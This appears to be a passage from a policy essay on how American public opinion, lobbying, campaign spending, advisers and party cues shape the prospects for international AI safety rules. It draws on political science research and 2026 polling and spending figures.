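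People who care about a foreign policy issue do not necessarily follow politics closely. Gabriel Almond expected foreign policy to influence mainly an "attentive public" of educated people who know about many issues. Krosnick argued instead that nobody has the time or emotional energy to care deeply about everything, so different people care about different issues because of self-interest, loyalty to other people or strongly held values. The survey supported both ideas. Knowledgeable people used their foreign policy views more when judging the candidates, and so did people who cared about a particular goal, but the two groups overlapped little more than they would by chance.

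The study has weaknesses. Anand and Krosnick did not adjust for party identification or domestic issues when they examined views on the goals. Someone who liked Gore's economic policy may have adopted his foreign policy views too, which would make those views look more influential than they were. The respondents were also more educated than the general population, and the survey recorded how much they liked the candidates in the summer rather than how they voted in November.

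The same pattern may apply to AI, though this is an inference. If it does, a small issue public could matter more than a large majority with mild views. Its members need not be experts. A parent who can't name the Speaker of the House may care more about controlling advanced AI than someone who reads the newspaper every day. But even a large issue public would have little effect on who becomes president if both candidates promised roughly the same AI policy.

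Anand and Krosnick asked about goals instead of methods because voters can't foresee the crises a president will face, so choosing a candidate who shares their aims may protect them better than checking positions on current proposals. Voters could judge a candidate's position on whether humans should keep control of AI without having a view on inspection rules. A candidate could then win support by endorsing that goal while rejecting the treaty that many experts considered necessary to reach it.

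### The Iran war

Public concern about a foreign policy issue can rise quickly, as it did with the war with Iran. In Gallup's survey, the share of Americans who named war in the Middle East as the most important problem rose from less than 0.5% in February 2026 to 5% in March and 8% in April. Another 5% named war in general in April. *In Their Own Words* (2026), from Napolitan News Service, reports that 29% of voters in a separate March poll named foreign policy or Iran as the most important issue, which moved the economy out of first place.

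Voters' attention soon moved back to the economy. When Napolitan News Service asked again in June, only 15% of voters named foreign policy, Iran or war, while 34% named the economy. In Gallup's polling, the share naming war in the Middle East had dropped to 3% by July.

But when asked to rate the war in October, many voters still called it important, months after other subjects had replaced it at the top of their minds. In AP-NORC's poll, 64% said the war was among the most important issues in their vote, and in Gallup's, 47% called the situation in Iran extremely important. A leader who looked only at the open questions might have underestimated the political damage from the war.

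The war also affected people who do not normally follow foreign affairs, through the price of fuel. In January and February, almost nobody told Gallup that fuel prices were the country's most important problem, but 4% did in May and June. In the Ipsos survey, 59% of respondents were not confident that peace negotiations would bring petrol prices back to normal. A voter who mentioned the economy that spring may have been reacting to the war.

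The war's importance to voters did not automatically give one party an advantage. Sanders and Catalini report that voters in both parties wanted Congress to prioritise ending the war, including at least half of Republicans who identified with Trump's political movement and half of those who did not.

The comparison with AI is limited because a war brings deaths, daily news and visible costs, and the president's responsibility for it is usually clear. A dispute over shared testing standards has none of these, even if the long-run stakes are as high as some researchers fear. The war therefore shows that voters' interest in foreign policy can rise, but not that warnings alone could make them care about international AI rules.

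### Looking strong

Even voters who pay attention may reward a leader for taking a position they disagree with. Friedman argues in *Issue-Image Tradeoffs and the Politics of Foreign Policy* that people choose a president partly for personal qualities, because nobody can predict which crises the winner will face. They want someone strong enough to protect the country, and they look for signs of strength in the policies candidates propose.

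Friedman calls a policy hawkish if it relies more on military force or makes fewer compromises with other countries. Candidates can easily present such policies as standing up to an adversary. Opponents can present compromise as weakness, as they did when Gerald Ford negotiated with the Soviet Union over arms and when Jimmy Carter supported the treaties that gave up the Panama Canal. A candidate may therefore have to choose between the policy most voters prefer and the one that gives the candidate the most appealing image.

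To test this, Friedman used surveys of 8,480 Americans from the presidential elections of 1980 to 2008. Respondents said how much they wanted the government to spend on defence, how much they thought each candidate would spend, and whether each seemed a strong leader. Except in 1980, the typical voter wanted spending to stay about the same. Yet on average, respondents rated the candidate they considered more hawkish 0.34 points higher for leadership on a four-point scale.

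Respondents saw more hawkish candidates as stronger and were more likely to vote for them, even after Friedman adjusted for party, ideology, several other characteristics and how closely each candidate's position matched the respondent's own. He made the last adjustment because people might simply have thought that a candidate who agreed with them was strong. Respondents did not generally see more hawkish candidates as more compassionate, decent or knowledgeable, so they were not just thinking well of their favourite in every respect.

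How hawkish the candidates seemed was only modestly linked to their leadership ratings. A typical difference in perceived hawkishness went with a change of 0.07 points in the ratings, compared with 0.51 points for a typical difference in party attachment. Friedman estimates that perceived strength accounted for 49% of the hawkish candidates' advantage in votes, but the true share could be anywhere from a quarter to all of it.

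In 2021, Friedman asked 1,000 people to rate invented presidential candidates, each with five foreign policy positions drawn at random from a list of 52. Hawkish positions made candidates seem stronger, even though respondents did not consistently prefer those policies. Because the positions were random, differences in the candidates' other qualities can't explain the result, whereas they might partly explain it in a survey of real candidates.

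Archives from the 1960 campaign suggest that politicians understand this trade-off. John F. Kennedy promised a military build-up even though fewer than a quarter of Americans wanted higher defence spending. His advisers thought the promise would make him look vigorous and his opponent, Richard Nixon, look complacent. The documents are good evidence of why Kennedy took the position, but they can't show that it won him the election.

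This research offers another explanation for the gaps political scientists have found between foreign policy and public opinion. A leader who rejects a popular policy may still be trying to please voters by looking strong. Friedman therefore thinks public opinion may affect foreign policy more than comparing polls with decisions suggests, and in a less desirable way.

Extending this from defence to AI is a plausible inference. An agreement that limited American companies in return for Chinese promises would be a compromise with a rival, and opponents could call the president naive even if most voters favoured it. Trump's insistence on beating China conveys strength more simply than a proposal to let inspectors visit data centres in both countries.

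The same reasoning also suggests two ways around the problem. Other studies that Friedman cites find that leaders with a hawkish reputation run less risk of looking weak when they choose a conciliatory policy. Trump might therefore risk less by making a deal with China than a president with a softer reputation would. He could also present strict inspections as proof that he had forced China to accept tough terms. To test whether voters would believe him, researchers could describe the same AI agreement with and without inspections and ask how strong the president seemed.

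### When a majority loses votes

A calculation with invented numbers can bring support and salience together. Suppose that 70% of 100,000 voters favour a treaty, 15% oppose it and 15% have no view. If the leader signs it, 2% of the supporters will switch their votes to the leader and 10% of the opponents will switch away.

| Group | Voters | Share who switch | Votes gained or lost by signing |
|---|---|---|---|
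| Supporters | 70,000 | 2% | +1,400 |
| Opponents | 15,000 | 10% | −1,500 |
| No view | 15,000 | 0% | 0 |

The leader loses 100 votes by signing a treaty that supporters favour by almost five to one. In general:

Net votes = *N* × (*s* × *a* − *o* × *b*)

Here *N* is the number of voters, *s* is the share who support the treaty, and *a* is the share of those supporters who would switch. The share who oppose it is *o*, and *b* is the share of those opponents who would switch. Signing breaks even when the gains equal the losses:

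*a* = (*o* × *b*) ÷ *s* = (0.15 × 0.10) ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.021

So the treaty gains the leader votes overall if more than about 2.1% of its supporters would switch their vote over it, which is just over 1,500 people instead of 1,400. The other 68,500 supporters may tell pollsters they want the treaty, but that won't affect the leader's vote.

Campaigners could try to change the result by winning over the undecided. If all 15,000 of them became supporters and 2% of them switched, the treaty would bring the leader 1,700 votes in total and put the leader 200 ahead. Raising the switching rate among existing supporters from 2% to 3% would work better, bringing in 2,100 votes and putting the leader 600 ahead without changing anyone's opinion of the treaty.

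By the same formula, signing loses votes despite majority support if opponents are more than *s* ÷ *o* times as likely to switch as supporters are. In the invented example, that ratio was about 4.7 and opponents were five times as likely to switch, so signing lost votes.

A minority that feels strongly may be able to outweigh the majority that supports international AI rules. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, likely voters supported shared safety standards by 55% to 26%, so the policy would lose a leader votes if opponents were a little more than twice as likely as supporters to switch their vote over it. Among Republicans, who supported the standards by 49% to 33%, opponents would need to be only about one and a half times as likely to switch. A Republican president who worried mainly about keeping the party's own voters could therefore see more risk in the policy than the national result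 suggests. But nobody has established that opponents feel more strongly. If both sides were equally likely to switch, the policy would gain a leader votes both nationally and among Republicans.

The calculation leaves out where voters live. A thousand extra votes in a state the leader is certain to win matter much less than a hundred in a close one. The calculation also counts every lost supporter equally, although one who switches to the other candidate changes the margin by two votes and one who stays home changes it by only one.

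More basically, leaders can't measure switching rates precisely. A poll of 1,000 people would contain about 700 supporters of the treaty. If 14 of them said they would switch, the estimate would be 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 1% to 3%. At the lower end, the leader would lose 800 votes by signing, and at the upper end, gain 600. People also find it hard to predict their own votes, so the true uncertainty is greater. A president could therefore see a large majority for the treaty in an accurate poll and still not know whether signing would win or lose votes.

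## How officials misjudge what the public wants

A president who weighs the votes for and against a treaty needs at least a rough idea of how many people support it, but many people who work on American foreign policy don't have one. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared what foreign policy professionals thought the public wanted with poll results, and found almost no relationship between the two. The professionals thought Americans were far more eager to withdraw from the world than the polls showed.

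### Twenty-four guesses

The data come from the series of Chicago Council surveys that Page and Jacobs also used. Seven pairs of surveys between 2004 and 2024 covered 4,852 leaders and 13,687 ordinary Americans. The leaders were executive branch officials, congressional aides, academics, think tank researchers, journalists and heads of interest groups. Many of them therefore influenced policy without making it. They gave their own opinions and estimated the public's, for example by guessing what percentage of Americans wanted the country to take an active part in world affairs.

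The leaders judged public opinion about right on one of the 24 questions, whether to use troops to protect the oil supply. Nineteen questions concerned internationalist policies, such as joining the International Criminal Court or sending weapons to Ukraine, and on average 80% of leaders underestimated public support for them. The other five concerned isolationist policies, such as cutting immigration or reducing the commitment to NATO, and on average 93% overestimated support.

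The correlation between the leaders' guesses and actual opinion was 0.06, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Underestimating public support would not by itself produce such a low correlation. If the leaders had guessed exactly 20 points too low on every question, the correlation would have been 1, because their guesses would still have risen and fallen with actual support. In a study of domestic policy, congressional staff underestimated support by a similar amount on each issue, and the correlation was 0.97. The foreign policy leaders guessed too low on policies that were mostly popular and too high on policies that were generally less so, so their guesses differed much less between the two groups than actual support did.

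The list of questions includes many repeats and has only 14 different questions. The one about an active part in world affairs appears in six of the seven surveys, so the same mistake is counted six times, although it did persist through four presidencies. The leaders guessed most accurately in 2024, mainly because public opinion had moved towards their guesses, especially on arming Ukraine.

### Projecting and stereotyping

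People who have to guess what strangers think can assume that the strangers agree with them, which psychologists call projection. They can also rely on a stereotype, a general picture of what such people are like. The psychologist Daniel Ames argued that people project onto groups they feel similar to and stereotype groups they feel different from. Kertzer and colleagues express the idea as a weighted average:

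Guess = *D* × own view + (1 − *D*) × stereotype

Here *D* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the guesser feels to the public. The guesser's own view counts as 100% for a supporter of the policy and 0% for an opponent. Suppose that 70% of the public really supports a policy, but the stereotype puts support at 40%. With these invented numbers, the formula gives four guesses:

| | Supporter guesses | Opponent guesses |
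|---|---|---|
| Feels similar to the public (*D* = 0.8) | 88% | 8% |
| Feels different from the public (*D* = 0.2) | 52% | 32% |

The surveys show that leaders mostly stereotyped the public. Leaders who supported a policy gave higher estimates of its popularity than those who opposed it, so they did project their own views onto the public to some extent. But if they had mostly projected, supporters would have overestimated a policy's popularity and opponents would have underestimated it. Instead, both groups were wrong in the same direction. Even supporters of internationalist policies underestimated how popular these were, and even opponents of isolationist policies overestimated public enthusiasm for them.

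The picture of Americans as isolationists is old. Cartoonists in the early 1940s drew them as an ostrich with its head in the sand. Barack Obama recalled in his memoirs that his chief of staff opposed intervening in Libya, arguing that voters had not punished the party in the midterms for doing too little in the Middle East.

Projection is more common in domestic politics, where American politicians also tend to think the public is more conservative than it is. Researchers often attribute such errors to who contacts politicians. Busby (2019) describes a study of more than 3,000 state legislators that attributed their errors to more frequent contact from conservatives. Lobbying is a weaker explanation for errors about foreign policy, because business groups mostly favour the trade and immigration that leaders thought the public disliked.

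### The NATO experiment

Kertzer and colleagues ran an experiment in 2018 with 588 foreign policy leaders and 1,000 members of the public to test whether the stereotype was responsible. Everyone read about an African dictatorship that had invaded a weaker neighbour and was killing civilians. Half read that NATO supported military action to push the invaders out, and the other half read that NATO opposed it. Respondents said whether they would support sending American troops and estimated how many other Americans would.

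NATO's support made the public much more favourable, but the leaders did not expect this. The approximate percentages below follow from the errors that Kertzer and colleagues report and from Busby's breakdown of the public's answers:

| | Public's actual support | Public's guess | Leaders' guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO supports the mission | 82% | 54% | 39% |
| NATO opposes the mission | 63% | 50% | 35% |
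| Difference in points | 19 | 4 | 4 |

Leaders' estimates of public opinion were about 15 points further off than those of ordinary Americans in both conditions. Congressional aides and executive branch officials did no better than academics, and the most educated leaders made the largest errors. But ordinary Americans also missed most of NATO's effect, so nearly everyone seems to find it hard to predict. The leaders' particular mistake was overestimating how reluctant the public was to begin with.

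Leaders who underestimated public support for trade and for an active role in the world also made larger errors about the mission. This fits the stereotype, but it would also happen if some leaders guessed low on every question of this kind. Guessing low can't be the whole explanation, because leaders overestimated support for cutting immigration and reducing the commitment to NATO. They also weren't just guessing near 50% to be safe, since they put support for the mission, which was very popular, well below half.

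The size of the error depends on what counts as support. The 82% includes 26% who supported the mission only "a little". Busby calculated that without them, support would still be 18 to 20 points above the leaders' guesses, which is less than half the original error.

The political scientist Kenneth Schultz objected that people can support an imaginary mission without facing its consequences, and that their support might drop once the parties disagreed and the news got worse. Public support for the real intervention in Libya never exceeded 47%. The leaders may have been predicting what the public would think later, in which case their guesses were quite sensible. This defence is weaker for the questions on trade and immigration, which were about present opinion and did not involve an imaginary crisis.

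The sample also matters. The researchers emailed more than 6,000 people, and roughly one in ten took part. Two-thirds of the participants were academics or think tank researchers, though many of them had served in government. No president or cabinet secretary is known to have taken the survey, and people at that level can commission their own polls.

### When leaders and the public disagree

Officials can understand the public's views and still disagree with them. *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (Logan, 2025) reports parallel experiments on the American public and on US military officers and strategists. The public was willing to support using nuclear weapons, while the officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant. Few people would want the officers and strategists to defer to majority opinion on whether to use nuclear weapons.

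Logan's explanation is that most citizens know little about nuclear weapons and seldom think about them. Those who knew more, or had thought more about the issue, gave answers closer to the professionals'. This can't prove that learning about the subject changes people's minds, because people who follow it may differ from others in other ways. But it gives officials reasonable grounds to discount a poll on a subject that most respondents have hardly considered.

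The same argument is weaker against domestic AI rules, since participants in the seven-country experiment who knew more about AI supported regulation more. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that respondents of higher social status were less likely than others to put safety before innovation, but did not differ significantly on whether rules should be national or international. These respondents were not officials, but if officials resemble them, those who assume the public shares their views will somewhat underestimate the demand for safety. They will misjudge support for international rules only if they hold a mistaken stereotype of the public.

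### Does the mistake extend to AI?

None of the 24 questions mentioned AI or any other technology. The closest, on supply chains, was whether Americans would pay higher prices to avoid depending on unfriendly countries. The questions most similar to one about an AI treaty date from 2004, when the Chicago Council asked about the Kyoto climate agreement, the International Criminal Court and obeying World Trade Organization rulings. Each would have limited what the United States could do, and the leaders underestimated public support for all three.

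People who attend international negotiations make similar errors. *United Nations Environment Assembly attendees underestimate public willingness to contribute* reports that 191 participants in the 2024 assembly guessed, on average, that 37% of people worldwide would give 1% of their income to climate action. The true figure was 69%. At least 24 of the participants were active negotiators, according to the Environmental Change Institute's *Policymakers underestimate public support for climate action*. Unlike the American foreign policy leaders, the attendees guessed about as accurately as the general population. Underestimating other people's generosity may therefore be a common human error that negotiators bring to their work.

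No published study seems to have measured whether American officials also underestimate public support for international AI rules, though it would be reasonable to expect that they do. Surveys of officials about AI mostly collect the officials' own opinions. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) describes a survey in which 57% of congressional aides favoured a combination of federal and state AI regulation, but that figure doesn't show what they thought voters wanted.

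Officials who underestimate public support for international coordination might also be less wrong about AI than about trade. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in May whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently, 51% chose coordination and 49% independence. Six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently. A guess that 40% wanted coordination would be 11 points too low for all voters but about right for Republicans. However, the AI Policy Institute found that more Republicans supported shared safety standards than opposed them, so even a well-informed official could conclude that Republicans favor or oppose coordination, depending on which poll they saw.

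Officials are more likely to badly misjudge public support for domestic AI rules than for international ones, because domestic support is larger and firmer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The explanation from domestic politics may apply here, since AI companies have much more reason to lobby against safety rules than business groups have to lobby against trade.

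### What congressional staff expect

The closest available measure of officials' beliefs about voters and AI is about how important voters find the issue. In April 2026, Punchbowl News asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to Americans in the midterm elections. Staff most often chose inflation and the cost of living (93%), followed by the economy (74%) and health care (37%). National security and foreign policy together got 23%. AI and data centres got 6%, with little difference between Democratic (7%) and Republican (5%) staff.

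This 6% is a share of staff, not their estimate of the share of voters who call AI important, so comparing it with the actual share of voters doesn't show that staff are out of touch. Suppose every staff member knew that exactly 20% of voters had AI among their top three issues, and that larger shares chose the cost of living, the economy and health care. Asked to name three issues, all of them would leave AI out, and the result would be 0% even though they were perfectly informed.

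The voter surveys also allowed different numbers of choices, and most did not combine AI with data centres. Timing is a further problem, because the staff answered between April 6 and 24, according to Punchbowl News' *Democratic Hill aides*. Desjardins and Anderson's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* explained that, by late summer, candidates were competing to respond to local opposition to data centres. Staff who left AI out in April might have included it in September.

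The sample was probably small as well. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) had 85 respondents. If the April edition had a similar number, 6% would be about five people, and even with a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 13%. The order of the issues, with the economy far ahead of AI, is more reliable.

### Would better information change policy?

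Misjudging public opinion can affect foreign policy decisions. Cori Dauber has argued that the Clinton administration withdrew from Somalia in 1993 because officials assumed that Americans would turn against the mission after US soldiers died in Mogadishu, although polls showed far more willingness to continue. Richard Sobel found that fear of public opposition also led the first Bush administration not to send peacekeepers to Bosnia in 1992, even though polls showed fairly high support for sending them.

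In both cases the polls already existed, so publishing more might not have helped. Officials who are confident they know what the public thinks can dismiss a surprising poll as badly worded or its results as likely to change. They may pay more attention when a researcher shows them the result directly, as in the experiments with Israeli and British legislators. But those experiments did not establish how long the effect lasts or whether it persists after legislators meet with a party strategist.

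Even an official who believes the new number may have no reason to act on it. Imagine an adviser who thinks that voters are evenly divided on shared AI safety standards, with 40% on each side. She then learns that the AI Policy Institute found 55% in favour and 26% against. How much this matters depends on how readily each side would change its vote, and the switching rates here are invented:

| Share who would switch their vote | What she first expected, per 1,000 voters | What she expects after seeing the poll |
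|---|---|---|
| 2% of supporters, 3% of opponents | Lose 4 votes | Gain about 3 votes |
| 2% of supporters, 5% of opponents | Lose 12 votes | Lose 2 votes |

In the first row, the poll changes her estimate of the standards' effect from a loss to a gain. In the second, she expects a smaller loss but would still advise against them. With these levels of support, correcting her mistake changes her advice only if opponents are between one and about 2.1 times as likely to switch as supporters. Below that range she would have favoured the standards anyway, and above it she would still oppose them.

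Officials can therefore misjudge how many people support a policy but still be right that few votes depend on it. Busby notes that his own surveys record what people think but not how deeply they care. Leaders may be listening to the most passionate citizens, whose views can differ from the average. When he checked whether people who follow foreign policy closely were more isolationist, he found that they supported engagement and trade more than the rest of the public did. But people with only some interest in foreign policy were more likely to have contacted a public official, so the people officials hear from may not be those who know the subject best.

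Better information about public opinion would probably have the most effect on officials who already favour international AI rules but think the public would never accept them. It would do less to persuade officials who oppose such rules for other reasons. The Trump administration, for example, could know the poll results and still keep all its objections.

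## How industry, security officials and party leaders outweigh or reshape opinion

Officials who know that most voters want AI rules still hear from people with more to gain or lose from each decision. AI companies employ lobbyists and pay for election campaigns, and security officials choose much of what a president reads. Party leaders can also persuade voters to change their minds.

### Why small groups win quiet fights

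The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few companies often organise better than millions of citizens. Everyone benefits from a safety rule whether or not they campaigned for it, so each citizen can leave the campaigning to others. A company that would pay much of the rule's cost has good reason to fight it, even alone.

Suppose an AI rule would cost each of five companies $1 billion and would be worth $40 to each of 250 million people. The public would gain $10 billion, twice the companies' combined loss. Suppose also that every $10 million of lobbying changes the rule's chance of passing by two percentage points. A company that spends $10 million against the rule saves $20 million on average, so lobbying pays even if the other four companies do nothing. A citizen who gives $20 to the campaign for the rule increases her expected benefit by far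 less than a cent.

Olson thought large groups could overcome this problem by offering members something extra, such as insurance. His theory is worse at explaining people who act from conviction, including those who fear AI enough to donate without expecting anything in return. These people belong to the issue public, and they are one reason the companies don't always win.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that business has the most influence when voters aren't paying attention. He studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, and found that managers usually got the rules they wanted. Politicians had little to gain from mastering a technical subject that voters ignored, so they deferred to managers' expertise and often left the details to working groups that managers dominated. But executive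 pay made voters angry, which gave politicians a reason to oppose the managers.

Candidates can win votes by opposing a local data centre, but few voters follow talks on how to test advanced models or inspect chips. The companies that build the models also know the most about them, so officials need their help to write a testing standard. Industry's advantage in these talks fits the statistical evidence that business leaders influence foreign policy officials more than the public does.

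An AI treaty would probably bring lobbyists to the White House as well as to Congress. *Elites in the Making and Breaking of Foreign Policy*, a research review by Saunders (2022), describes this pattern in trade policy, citing the political scientists Helen Milner and Dustin Tingley. Lobbyists tended to include the White House when the subject was a free trade agreement or the World Trade Organization, where the president is most involved. Voters rarely learn what a company told a president's staff, though they can look up how a senator voted.

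### What companies spend on lobbying

Lobbyists in Washington reported earning almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

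The technology industry now spends about as much on lobbying as the arms industry. Fortune (2026) reported that 11 leading technology companies spent $20 million in the first quarter. The eight largest American defence contractors spent $19.7 million in the second, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Not all of the technology companies' spending concerns AI, since Meta's lobbyists also work on privacy and children's online safety.

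Lobbying totals also don't show whether a company wants stricter or weaker rules. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter lobbying on AI safety standards, export controls, cybersecurity and other subjects. Its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. Of the subjects Anthropic disclosed, export controls are the closest to foreign policy, but a government can impose them without an agreement with other states.

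The AI industry spends heavily on politics, and the 2026 elections showed that some of its money supports regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, therefore overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

### Two networks of campaign money

A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

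Two rival networks led the spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its donors include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

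The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote a state AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. The table compares that race with some of the closest contests in November:

| Contest | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
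| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), together with a super PAC that supports data centres | None listed | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Florida's 25th District | About $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | About $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Montana's 1st District | About $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None listed | Flint conceded |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | About $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

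Neither network's spending produced the result it wanted. Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him, but he still lost. Leading the Future did not gain an opponent of regulation either, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

Counting wins is a poor way to measure the influence of this money, because super PACs choose their races and can achieve a high success rate by backing likely winners, without changing any results. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) reported that candidates backed by Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, won all 74 races in which they were the favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

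Campaign money can also influence legislators without winning elections. A legislator who saw $8.1 million spent to defeat Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill. The money would then have worked without changing any voter's mind, and its effect would leave no record. White argues that the crypto industry's power in Congress depends largely on this kind of fear, and that the industry's losses in November weakened that power. Other legislators may just as well have learned from South Carolina, where the winner mocked her opponent as "Data Center Darline".

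The networks became more cautious as the general election approached. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, Sledge calculated. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. This retreat fits Culpepper's theory, since the public had become angry about data centres and jobs. But primaries have fewer voters, so the networks may have thought their money would have more effect there.

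These contests were about domestic regulation, especially whether states could make their own AI rules, so they are weak evidence of how the companies would respond to a treaty. Some might oppose any limit, while others might prefer one that also bound their foreign competitors. OpenAI's president helped to fund the campaign for light regulation, but Altman supported Amodei's call in September for developers to slow down together.

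Many Americans would doubt AI companies' motives even if the companies asked for stricter rules. In Verasight's June 2026 survey of 1,690 adults, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% thought the AI industry's regulatory proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. Company leaders who call for international AI rules may therefore find it easier to persuade officials than voters.

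### What advisers put in front of a president

Presidents can't study every subject, so they depend on officials to gather information and suggest what to do. Saunders describes research showing that the formal structure of a government affects which options its leaders consider. For example, an adviser might give the president only two choices on AI, limiting American companies alone or imposing no limits. The president might then choose no limits without ever considering an international agreement with inspections, even if most voters would have preferred one.

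In earlier research, Saunders found that the same advisers behave differently under an experienced president than under an inexperienced one. Advisers who expect the president to spot a weak argument have more reason to check it first. A president who knows little about foreign policy delegates more, so the advisers' biases have a greater effect.

By 2026 Trump had spent more than five years as president, but his experience of trade talks might not help him judge whether inspectors could find a secret training run. Few officials can judge that either. Saunders cites the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who argued in 2020 that American decision-makers lacked technical understanding of AI. The pair worried that this would slow the government's adoption of AI, but it could also make officials depend on a few specialists when assessing a treaty.

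Presidents choose their advisers, so an adviser's influence is hard to prove. If an adviser and a president both oppose global AI rules, the adviser may have persuaded the president, or the president may have picked someone who already agreed. Public statements can't show which happened, because officials are supposed to defend the president's policy whether or not they shaped it.

Republican leaders twice failed to add a ban on state AI regulation to bills that Congress had to pass. According to *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), Trump then ordered David Sacks, an AI investor who advised him on AI and cryptocurrency, and the White House science and technology director to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI. The order gave both officials a say over what Congress would consider, but it doesn't show that Sacks's investments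 affected his advice or that he had persuaded Trump to want light rules. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published its own proposal soon afterwards, but the timing doesn't show whether the White House used it.

Security officials can also favour more control over companies. Axios reported that the export controls that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 left the company hurrying to negotiate. This is direct evidence that the government could overrule a leading AI company on security grounds. Security officials might therefore support international limits if they thought they would keep dangerous capabilities away from enemies.

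The evidence on international AI rules is weaker. American officials have publicly argued against global governance, but published records don't seem to show an adviser removing an agreement from the president's options or talking him out of one. Internal memos could show this, but governments usually keep them secret for years.

Some evidence suggests that warnings about China help people get their way in Washington. A senior fellow at the research organisation New America called it an open secret: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which quotes her, accepts that some people who make the argument believe it, while others want government contracts or looser regulation. Her remark is an informed observer's judgment about Washington in general and doesn't identify a decision on AI that the argument changed.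 The security argument can still be right when the person making it stands to gain.

Saunders stresses that advisers often fail to get what they want. They compete with one another, and political ambition can outweigh their judgment. Before the Iraq War, many Democratic senators had serious doubts but voted for it because they thought it would help them run for president. Officials who privately favour an AI agreement might likewise oppose it to avoid looking weak on China.

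### When leaders change opinion

Voters who know little about an issue may adopt the position of a leader they trust. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that a leader's stated position, known as an elite cue, can affect people only if they notice it, and that people tend to resist cues from the other party. Well-informed voters on both sides usually move in the same direction when the two parties' leaders agree, and move apart when the leaders disagree.

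AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), so party leaders may still be able to change many people's views. The Annenberg Public Policy Center similarly describes the public as "waiting to see what politicians will do". In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55% of likely voters supported shared safety standards with other countries. If a third of those voters were Republicans, and Trump's opposition reduced their support by 15 percentage points, national support would fall to 50%, no longer a majority, even if no Democrats changed their minds.

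Republicans are already more likely than Democrats to consider American leadership in AI important (54% versus 34%), according to the Pew Research Center. They may be following Trump, who has often spoken of dominating AI, but many of them probably wanted their country to be dominant before he said anything about AI. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. People who know AI applications better also consider American leadership more important, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*. They may have heard more about the race with China or may just find AI more useful.

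Experiments with randomly assigned messages can do better. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, describes one with 2,000 American adults. Everyone read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read a short news article with one of three messages:

- A senior National Security Council official said the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
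- Elon Musk warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- The physicist Stephen Hawking urged people to use AI for the good of humanity, in an article that also warned of war.

On average, respondents weakly agreed with investing more in military AI, even if it made the arms race worse. They also weakly agreed with cooperating with China, which could include common safety standards, even if the United States had to give up some advantages. People's answers on one policy hardly predicted their answers on the other (a correlation of −0.05).

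The messages from the security official and Hawking did little to change support for either policy. Musk's warning reduced average agreement with military investment by 27%, which doesn't mean that 27% of people changed their minds. People who read his warning were also more likely to see the two policies as alternatives. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that a warning about an arms race needs to explain this trade-off.

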